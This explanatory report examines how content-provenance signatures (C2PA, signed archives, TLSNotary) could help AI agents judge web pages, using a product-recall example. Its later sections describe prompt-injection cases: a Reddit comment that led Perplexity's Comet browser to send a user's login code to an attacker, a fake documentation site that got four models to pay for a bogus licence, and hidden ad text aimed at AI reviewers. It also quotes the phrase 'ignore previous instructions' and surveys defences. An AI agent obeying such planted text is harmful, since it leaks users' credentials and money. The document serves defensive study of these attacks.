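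The news industry has its own list of verified publishers that sign their work with C2PA certificates, run by IPTC, a standards body for the industry. Quinn (2025) reported in slides for an IPTC conference that France Télévisions was signing its daily news content. In October 2026, Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced a trial by the British government. An agent that checks recall notices would need a similar list of manufacturers or safety regulators.

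Validators also differ in what they check. One from Encypher, a company that sells signing services, trusts only the authorities that the calling program supplies, and reports a certificate's revocation status as unknown if the file contains no usable evidence about it. A harness that treats "unknown" as "valid" could accept a certificate that the authority has revoked. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Content Credentials Alpha 2 Tightens C2PA Verification but Leaves Trust Gaps* (2026) reports fixes to several errors that could have made an extension for Drupal, a content management system, give the wrong verdict on a signed file.

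Signing devices can fail as well. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its authenticity service, and then revoked its certificates, after a user showed that the Z6III camera's multiple-exposure mode would sign a picture built on an unsigned file. The cryptography worked correctly, but the camera signed an image it had not captured. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), concludes that ordinary offline cameras can't give high-confidence results without a secure enclave, which is protected hardware where the signing takes place. C2PA's certificates can now state how secure the signing device is, so a harness could treat images from weakly protected cameras with more caution.

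### Manifests for text and web pages

The recall notice is harder to sign than the photograph, because text has no standard place for hidden data. C2PA (2026) announced support for plain text in version 2.3 of the standard, but that version's list of supported formats didn't include HTML, the format of most web pages. Version 2.4 covers both plain text and HTML, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

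| Method | Where the manifest goes | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured text | In invisible characters after the text | Plain text, Markdown |
| Structured text | In a marked block inside a comment or the file's opening data | Program code, Markdown |
| HTML | In a script element or behind a link, in the page's head | Web pages |

The invisible characters are variation selectors, normally used to choose which form of the preceding character to display. There are 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any manifest as a string of them. A 5,000-byte manifest becomes 5,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 20,000 bytes in UTF-8, the web's usual text encoding, while the visible text of a short recall notice might take up 2,000.

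Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. The body that maintains Unicode has generally held that such information belongs in a structured format, and it has abandoned earlier attempts to put language tags into plain text. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to interfere with searching or displaying text. But many programs remove invisible characters, sometimes as a precaution against hidden instructions, and would also remove the manifest.

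A web page can contain its manifest or link to a copy stored elsewhere. According to writerslogic's *c2pa-html 0.1.0*, a software library for this method, if the manifest is in the page, the digest covers every byte except the script element that holds it. If the page only links to the manifest, the digest covers the whole page, including the link, so changing where the link points causes a mismatch.

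Suppose the manufacturer computes the digest of the finished notice, signs it and inserts the manifest. The harness fetches the page, cuts out the script element, computes the digest of the rest and finds that it matches the signed digest. If the CDN changes 4471 to 4477, the digests no longer match. As with signed exchanges, harmless rewriting by the CDN also breaks the match, so the manufacturer would have to sign the page after the last rewrite or turn the rewriting off.

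The digest covers only the HTML file, not what scripts add or change later in the browser.

C2PA can now mark which paragraphs of a document an AI system wrote or changed. A simpler proposal, *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* from the W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group, lets authors label parts of a page in its HTML. These labels have no signature of their own, so anyone who can edit the page can edit them too.

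### How manifests disappear

Cloudflare's Markdown conversion would delete a manifest stored in a script element, and its digest wouldn't match the Markdown anyway. The CDN could sign a new manifest that names the HTML page as the parent and records the conversion. The agent would then know who had converted the notice, but it would still have to trust that the converter had kept the table of lots.

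Copying can also affect whether the check succeeds. If a shop copies the full text of the notice, it may also copy the invisible characters at the end, and the check can then succeed on the shop's website. If it copies only the sentence with the lot numbers, it leaves the manifest behind. If it copies the manifest but shortens the text, the digest won't match, even if every remaining lot number is right.

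Even if a manifest reaches the harness intact, the harness may discard it, because extracting text from HTML normally drops the page's head, where the manifest is. A model can't verify a signature by reading it, so the harness has to check the manifest first and give the model the result. It also has to keep that result separate from the page's text, because a forged notice could contain the sentence "This page has a valid signature from the manufacturer".

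It is unclear whether any AI product checks manifests when it retrieves a page.

Pictures also lose their manifests on social media. C2PA acknowledges in its implementation guidance that platforms routinely remove or corrupt the data attached to a file, often while resizing it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. That test measured what viewers saw on one occasion. Figures on how often CDNs keep manifests are hard to find. Cloudflare introduced a setting in 2025 that preserves Content Credentials when it resizes images, but customers have to turn it on.

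### Recovering a lost manifest

C2PA's remedy is to store a second copy of the manifest in an online repository and use the picture itself to find it. One way is to hide an identifier in the picture's pixels as a watermark, which the harness reads to look up the manifest. Another is to compute a fingerprint from the picture's general appearance, which requires no hidden data. A resized copy has the same or nearly the same fingerprint, so the repository returns any manifest whose fingerprint is close enough.

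This tolerance is risky for the buyer. Photographs of labels with lots 4471 and 4477 look almost identical, so a fingerprint that still matches after resizing may also match after the digit is changed. The repository would then return the genuine manifest for the altered photograph. A watermark may survive the same edit and lead to the same mistake. C2PA recommends comparing fingerprints to catch a watermark that somebody has moved to another picture, but here the fingerprints might match. A digest mismatch wouldn't reveal the alteration, because a resized copy of the genuine photograph also fails to match.

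C2PA therefore advises that a person review anything a fingerprint search returns. If the repository also holds the original picture, an agent could do part of this review itself by comparing the lot number on both copies. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints unsuitable for high-confidence results but useful to investigators. They prefer a watermark that leads to a securely signed manifest, and recommend showing people thumbnails of the source images and where they were edited.

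They are partly concerned about what they call reversal attacks, which make genuine content look artificial or artificial content look genuine. A label such as "edited with AI" could discredit the engineer's photograph even if software had only brightened its background. A label that shows where the edit was would let the buyer see that the edit hadn't changed the lot number.

Recovering a manifest can also expose a false history. In an example from C2PA's guidance, a man takes an old video of civil unrest, replaces its manifest with his own and presents the video as recent. A news producer searches a repository with the video's fingerprint and finds the original manifest, whose time stamp is years older. This works only because the woman who filmed the video had stored her manifest in that repository.

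### What a valid or missing manifest means

Young and colleagues note that valid provenance doesn't prove that content is true, and that people's trust in it depends on how far they trust the signer. If the manufacturer deliberately leaves lot 4471 out of a notice and signs it, the validator reports no error.

The standard's defenders reply that it was never meant to detect falsehoods. C2PA's principles rule out judging whether provenance is "good" or "bad", and its validators establish only that the statements belong to the content, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. Defenders value signatures because they protect honest publishers from impersonation and give readers somebody to hold responsible. A broadcaster can prove a video is its own even if nobody else signs anything.

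The reply is fair, and it matters a good deal to the buyer. A valid manifest from the manufacturer rules out a CDN, a shop or a relay as the source of a wrong lot number, leaving only the manufacturer and anyone else who can use its signing key.

A missing manifest is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 1 percent of the recall notices an agent reads have a false lot number, and that 2 percent of the honest notices have manifests but none of the false ones do. Of 10,000 notices, 100 are false and 9,702 are honest but have no manifest. The chance that a notice without a manifest is false is 100 in 9,802, or 1.02 percent, which is barely above the original 1 percent. If 95 percent of honest notices had manifests, only 495 honest ones would lack them, and the chance would rise to 100 in 595, or about 17 percent.

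The same reasoning applies to a single publisher. If the agent knows that this manufacturer signs every notice, an unsigned one is a serious warning. As with signed exchanges, the agent has to learn that the publisher always signs from somewhere other than the page.

Some honest people also have good reasons not to sign. In August 2026, Masnick described on the technology blog Techdirt a concern raised by the human rights group WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker enters her name and email address when she installs C2PA-enabled software. She later wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but its manifest could identify her. If agents distrusted everything without a manifest, they would penalise sources who had removed one for their own safety.

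### A web format with provenance built in

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) proposes ATML, a format for separate agent pages that publishers would generate from the same database as their HTML pages. Each ATML page would have a signed certificate, based on C2PA, with the publisher's identity, a digest of the text, references to its sources and a declared level of human supervision. The levels run from 0, for AI text that nobody has reviewed, to 3, for text written entirely by people.

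This would avoid the conversion problem, because the manufacturer would sign the text that the agent reads. If a shop copied the notice and cited it properly, the agent could also follow the reference to the manufacturer's signed version and compare the lot numbers. But the manufacturer would again be publishing one version for people and another for agents, and its signature wouldn't show that the two match.

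Bandara and colleagues admit that a publisher with its own key can still declare a false level of supervision. They argue that the signature makes the lie traceable and that the authorities could then revoke the publisher's key, much as the law punishes false advertising. This deterrent works best against companies with a reputation to protect. A content farm could register a new name. Somebody would also have to investigate each case before revoking a key.

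In *Beyond the Document*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) go further and put a report's underlying records into the same signed package as the report. They note that a signature "records what was issued; it does not make every statement true". They tested four packages with 400 questions. A reader with the full package succeeded on 96 percent of them, while a reader with the same rules and a plain search of the source files succeeded on 86 percent. The result supports giving agents more of the evidence behind a page, but it doesn't test the signatures. The researchers confirmed that the files matched their digests, but not that the signers were who they appeared to be.

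### Proving later what the agent saw

Suppose the agent reads a notice that doesn't list lot 4471, the buyer buys the heater, and it catches fire. The manufacturer insists that its notice listed the lot all along. The buyer needs evidence of what the agent received that day.

The easiest case is a notice with a valid manifest. The harness can save the file, and anyone can check the manufacturer's signature later without trusting the buyer. A trusted time stamp from that day also shows that the signature already existed, so a thief could not have made it afterwards with a stolen key.

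Most pages have no such signature, and an ordinary TLS connection doesn't leave proof either, because the client has the same session keys as the server. The harness can save the page and have a time-stamping service sign its digest, but this shows only that the file existed by the time of signing, and the buyer could have edited it before then.

A signed web archive is made by another party, an archiving service, which visits the address, stores the server's responses and signs a list of their digests. Webrecorder, a project that makes archiving software, has published such a signing method for WACZ, a file format for archived pages. The service can identify itself with a certificate for its own domain and add a time stamp. The signature shows which service made the record and that nobody has altered it since.

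The manufacturer then has to trust the archive instead of the buyer. An archive that records what its server received may also have received a different page from the buyer's, since the site could have shown it another country's list or recognised it as a bot. An archive made by the buyer's software and signed with the buyer's key is no better as evidence than the saved file. Copies from two or three independent archives are stronger evidence, particularly if they date from the same hour.

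TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, addresses the weakness in TLS. It splits the client's side of the connection between the harness and a second party, the notary, so that each holds a share of the session keys. In a toy version with four-bit keys, the harness might hold 1010 and the notary 0110. The key has a 1 wherever the two shares differ, so it is 1100. Neither party can work out the key from its own share.

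The protocol then runs in this order:

1. The harness and the notary carry out the TLS handshake together, using a method that lets two computers calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. To the manufacturer's server this looks like an ordinary connection.
2. They use their shares to encrypt the request for the recall notice. The server sends its encrypted reply.
3. The harness commits itself to the encrypted reply, so it can't exchange it for another one later.
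4. The notary releases what the harness needs to decrypt the reply. By now it is too late to forge a different one.
5. The notary signs a statement about the session. The harness can later reveal the paragraph with the lot numbers and hide private details such as a login cookie.

The notary never has to see the notice. The method requires extra computation and traffic, which an agent might accept for an expensive purchase but not for every page it opens.

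The protocol assumes that the harness and the notary don't collude. Together they hold the whole key and could forge any page, so a notary run by the buyer, or by the company that runs the agent, would not convince the manufacturer. In a simpler design, the notary is a proxy that records the encrypted traffic, and the harness later proves what the traffic contained. This design also assumes that the harness can't interfere with the network between the proxy and the real site.

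| Record | What it can show | What it depends on | How it could still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved page with a time stamp | The file existed by that time | The harness's operator | The operator edits the page first |
| Signed web archive | The archive recorded this response | The archive and its connection | The site sent the archive another version |
| TLS notary | The server sent these bytes in this session | A notary independent of the client | The two collude, or a CDN had altered the page |
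| Page with the publisher's manifest | The publisher signed this content | The publisher's key and the trust list | The publisher signed something false |

A notarised session also proves only what the connected server sent. If the CDN had dropped lot 4471, the record would accurately show the CDN's incomplete list, even though the manufacturer's own server had the right one. If the agent read the notice from an AI company's index, the session was with the AI company and doesn't prove what the manufacturer's site showed that day.

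None of these methods records what happened inside the harness. The saved response may list lot 4471 while the model received a shortened text that stopped just before it. To show what the model received, the harness would also have to save the exact text it gave the model, and time-stamp it before anyone knew there would be a dispute. Even then, only the company that ran the harness could vouch that the model read that text.

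## Does an authentic page protect an agent from planted instructions?

Suppose a perfect check could detect every difference between the page a publisher's server sent and the page an agent's harness received. The buyer's agent opens the manufacturer's recall notice, and the check finds none. Below the list of lots, a customer has posted a comment telling AI assistants to assure buyers that the recall is over. The manufacturer's server sent the comment with the notice, so the page is authentic, but an agent that obeys the comment still misleads the buyer.

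The check catches a planted instruction only if somebody added it between the publisher's server and the harness, so its value to the buyer depends on who plants instructions and where.

### The Reddit comment

A case from August 2025 worked much like the customer's comment. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib describe a flaw in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. Both work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, a user opened a Reddit post and clicked Comet's button to summarise the page. One comment under the post contained instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks it.

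Comet gave the page's text to its model without separating it from the user's request. The assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a login code for their Perplexity account, read the code in their Gmail and posted both as a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the account.

Nobody had tampered with the page. Reddit published the comment as its author wrote it, and a signature from Reddit would have covered the comment too. The same-origin policy didn't help either, because Comet was acting with the user's access to every site they were logged in to.

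Perplexity's first fix, two days after Brave reported the flaw, was incomplete. In a later test, the flaw appeared to be fixed, but Brave found after publishing that it wasn't. Chaikin and Sahib's proposed remedies all apply to the browser and its agent. They include treating every page as untrusted, checking each action against the user's request, and asking the user before doing anything sensitive, such as sending an email.

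### Who plants instructions on live sites

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, published in April 2026, reports a search of 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases, such as variants of "ignore previous instructions", and reviewed the matches by hand because many pages quote these phrases only to explain them. Of 27,860 matches, 12,075 were real injections, found on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387.

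The researchers sorted the Common Crawl injections by who had introduced them:

| Who introduced the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors to a platform, for example through job advertisements | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, for example through comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Operators dominate the count partly because one server setting can add the same instruction to thousands of pages. More than half of their injections were in HTTP headers, which browsers don't show. Visitors' comments made up less than 2 percent of the injections but affected 28 percent of the hosts.

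Across all three sources, 8,894 injections were meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by telling them to output nonsense such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing content or personal information, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for instance by getting an automated job application to include a telltale phrase. There were 1,521 that promoted a product, a person or a site, 13 that were meant to steal data, and 2,632 that had no clear purpose beyond overriding the model's instructions. One injection could have several aims, so the counts can overlap.

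Google also searched Common Crawl for planted instructions and found mostly the work of individual website authors who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, but it saw malicious injections rise 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026.

These instructions rarely worked. In the April study, 13 models summarised pages containing 100 of the injections. They obeyed in 3.9 percent of runs when given plain text and 1.1 percent when given HTML. HTML can show that a sentence is in a hidden element, whereas plain text makes it look like part of the article. Some of the difference arose because long HTML files exceeded some models' input limits and produced errors instead of summaries. Even so, a harness that verifies a page and then strips it to text may remove clues that would have exposed an injection.

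### How far the counts can be trusted

The figures suggest that most injections are in pages delivered exactly as published, but they don't prove it, because the April study had no category for intruders or intermediaries. If an intruder had edited a site's template, or a faulty or malicious edge script had added a header, the researchers could have counted the text as the operator's.

Older copies of the pages make it unlikely that the injections were added on the way to Common Crawl's crawler. The researchers retrieved copies that the Internet Archive had saved about three months earlier, and 93 percent already contained an injection. A machine that altered only Common Crawl's traffic could not have changed the Archive's copies, though a CDN or a long-term intruder could have changed both.

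Common Crawl also doesn't fetch pages through a buyer's office proxy, browser extensions or AI router, so the counts cover only pages as sites serve them to a crawler, not instructions added later. They also leave out cloaked pages served only to agents, though those pages too arrive as their publishers intended. The totals are a lower bound because the search relied on known phrases, mostly in English.

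### Pages that attackers own

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In both, the attackers built their own websites and pushed them up the search results.

One site posed as documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler tested the site in a sandbox on an agent that had a payment tool and no spending limit, running the agent with each of 26 models. Four made the payment.

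The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told models to treat it as the authoritative source. According to Zscaler's own report, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, no model accepted the fake when it could also see the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another.

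A perfect authenticity check would have passed both sites, because the attackers published them. But a harness could have exposed the imitation by comparing the domain in the fake site's certificate with the publisher named in its structured data, which was DeBank's real domain.

Advertisers can also plant instructions in their own pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, by the Unit 42 research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for military glasses that contained hidden text instructing AI reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked on a deployed system.

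| Who plants the text | Recorded example | Would a perfect check of the delivered page catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The site's owner | The fake software documentation | No, the page is as published |
| A visitor | The Reddit comment | No, the site published the comment |
| An advertiser | The scam advertisement | No, and a script that adds an advertisement in the browser acts after delivery |
| An intruder on the server | No separate count in the April study | Only if the publisher signed the page earlier, with a key the intruder can't use |
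| An intermediary | Proxies that inserted advertising code | Yes for a proxy, and for a CDN if the publisher signs first, but not for an extension or AI router that acts later |

The proxy studies didn't look for instructions aimed at agents.

### What an integrity check still adds

An authenticity check is most useful on pages where the publisher controls all the text. If the manufacturer is honest and its recall notice has no comments or advertisements, the main risks are that an intruder or a machine between the server and the agent changes the notice. A signature made before the notice leaves the company removes most of that risk. The same signature would remove little of the risk on Reddit, where anybody can post.

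A signature also helps show who is responsible for a planted instruction. If Reddit had signed its page, an investigator could rule out a proxy as the source, and Reddit could look up which account had posted the comment.

A harness can also use a page's source to decide what the agent may do after reading it. It might let the agent answer the buyer's question from the manufacturer's notice, but require the buyer's approval before the agent acts on anything from an unknown shop. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues explain in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) that such rules can limit what untrusted text can cause. If the harness can't confirm the source, anyone on the network route can pose as the manufacturer and get its privileges.

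But Chang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who poisons a trusted source can evade rules written for untrusted ones. A single label for the whole recall page would give the customer's comment the same standing as the manufacturer's list. An agent can also lose the label when it saves a sentence from an untrusted page in its long-term memory, and may then treat that sentence as trusted guidance in a later session.

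### Whether a trusted name makes bad text more persuasive

A "verified" label might make matters worse if the model or the buyer takes it to mean "true". Several experiments have tested how models respond to the names of sources.

In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models that searched for products, hotels and papers. When a worse item, which met one fewer of the user's requirements, came from a source the model preferred and a better item came from one it disfavored, the model chose the worse item about two-thirds of the time. Models chose an item more often when it was given a preferred source's label, and hiding the sources weakened the preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models also chose news stories largely by outlet rather than content. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), all the tested models preferred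 information with a named source.

These preferences would matter less if models preferred reliable sources. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them what figure a named news site gave, and asked again. The models should have moved further towards the figure when the site was more reliable, but they did little better than chance at this. A site's popularity influenced them about twice as much as its reliability. They did better when first asked to rate the site's reliability. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, so the results may not hold for current models, but the newer and larger models tested were no better at weighing sources.

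The effect also depends on the task. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models rated an answer about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt attributed it to them instead of another assistant. But when the answer was wrong, they corrected it every time, whichever attribution the prompt gave. A familiar name may therefore influence a close choice between two shops without hiding an obvious error, but a wrong lot number isn't obvious, since nothing else on the page contradicts it.

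An instruction's location can affect whether an agent obeys it. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.4 followed an unsafe instruction 2.6 times more often when it appeared in a software project's documentation file than when it appeared in another location. Programmers often put real instructions in such files, which may explain part of the difference.

These experiments varied names and locations, so it is unclear whether a note such as "signature valid" would affect a model in the same way. A cautious harness could avoid the problem by using the result of the signature check only in its own code and keeping it out of the model's prompt. The harness could block a page that fails the check, and it would not let the text of a page that passes start a purchase. If the harness shows the result to the buyer, "sent by the manufacturer's website" is safer wording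 than "verified".

### Protection after the page arrives

Other proposals protect the page's text once the harness has it. *A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) presents a security layer for agents, also called A2AS, that includes "authenticated prompts". The agent's software wraps each input in tags that mark it as coming from the user or a tool, and adds a hash computed from details such as the input's content and origin. Software can later recompute the hash and reject an input that has changed. This also leaves a record that an investigator can check.

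The hash covers whatever arrived, so if a CDN changed lot 4471 to 4477, A2AS would preserve 4477. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant receives 1,337 emails as a single tool response with a hash, and one of the emails contains an injection. The hash doesn't reveal the injection. The model spots it with the help of separate rules in its prompt to distrust outside content. Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that models may interpret such rules differently, and leave benchmarks to later work.

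A hash of the prompt could in principle reveal changes made by an AI router, but the AI company would have to check the hash after the prompt passed through the router. The hash would also need a secret key that the router didn't have.

In May 2026, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, proposed a broader standard. They compare an agent to a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions and must preserve its meaning. An agent should likewise turn the user's request into actions that match it. They argue that this requires four conditions:

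| Condition | What it requires | Example for the heater |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Integrity | Every action traces back to the user's instructions | The agent ignores the comment that tells it to say the recall is over |
| Data Flow Integrity | Private data goes only where the rules allow | The buyer's address doesn't end up in a public reply |
| Judgment Integrity | Irrelevant text doesn't change a decision | "Experts love this heater" doesn't change the advice |
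| Tool Integrity | Each tool does only what it declares | The page fetcher doesn't also read the buyer's files |

None of the 11 defences they examined met all four. CaMeL, which takes the agent's plan only from the user's request, fully met the conditions for instructions and data flow but not the other two. Judgment Integrity is the hardest, because the agent has to read the notice to reach a decision and so can't shut it out. Qu and colleagues define this condition with a formula:

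J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

Here q is the buyer's question, d is the notice, δ is added text, and J is the agent's decision. The formula requires the decision to stay the same with or without the added text only when that text is irrelevant, meaning that it doesn't change the correct answer. A changed lot number is relevant, so the formula doesn't cover it. An agent could satisfy all four conditions and still tell the buyer that a heater from lot 4471 is safe. The framework treats web pages as untrusted data however they arrive, and none of its conditions requires a page to match the one its author published.

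Whether a page is the one its author published matters most when the user tells the agent to follow it. In an example from Qu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to follow a recipe, which authorises it to carry out the steps on the page. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, tested three Claude models in Claude Code. By default, they didn't act on instructions in a site's headers, but when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions, they obeyed in seven of nine runs.

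If the buyer tells the agent to follow the manufacturer's steps for returning a heater, anyone who can alter the page in transit can insert instructions covered by the buyer's permission. An integrity check would prevent this, but it wouldn't stop a customer from planting instructions in a comment below the steps, so the harness would also have to limit the permission to the text the manufacturer wrote.
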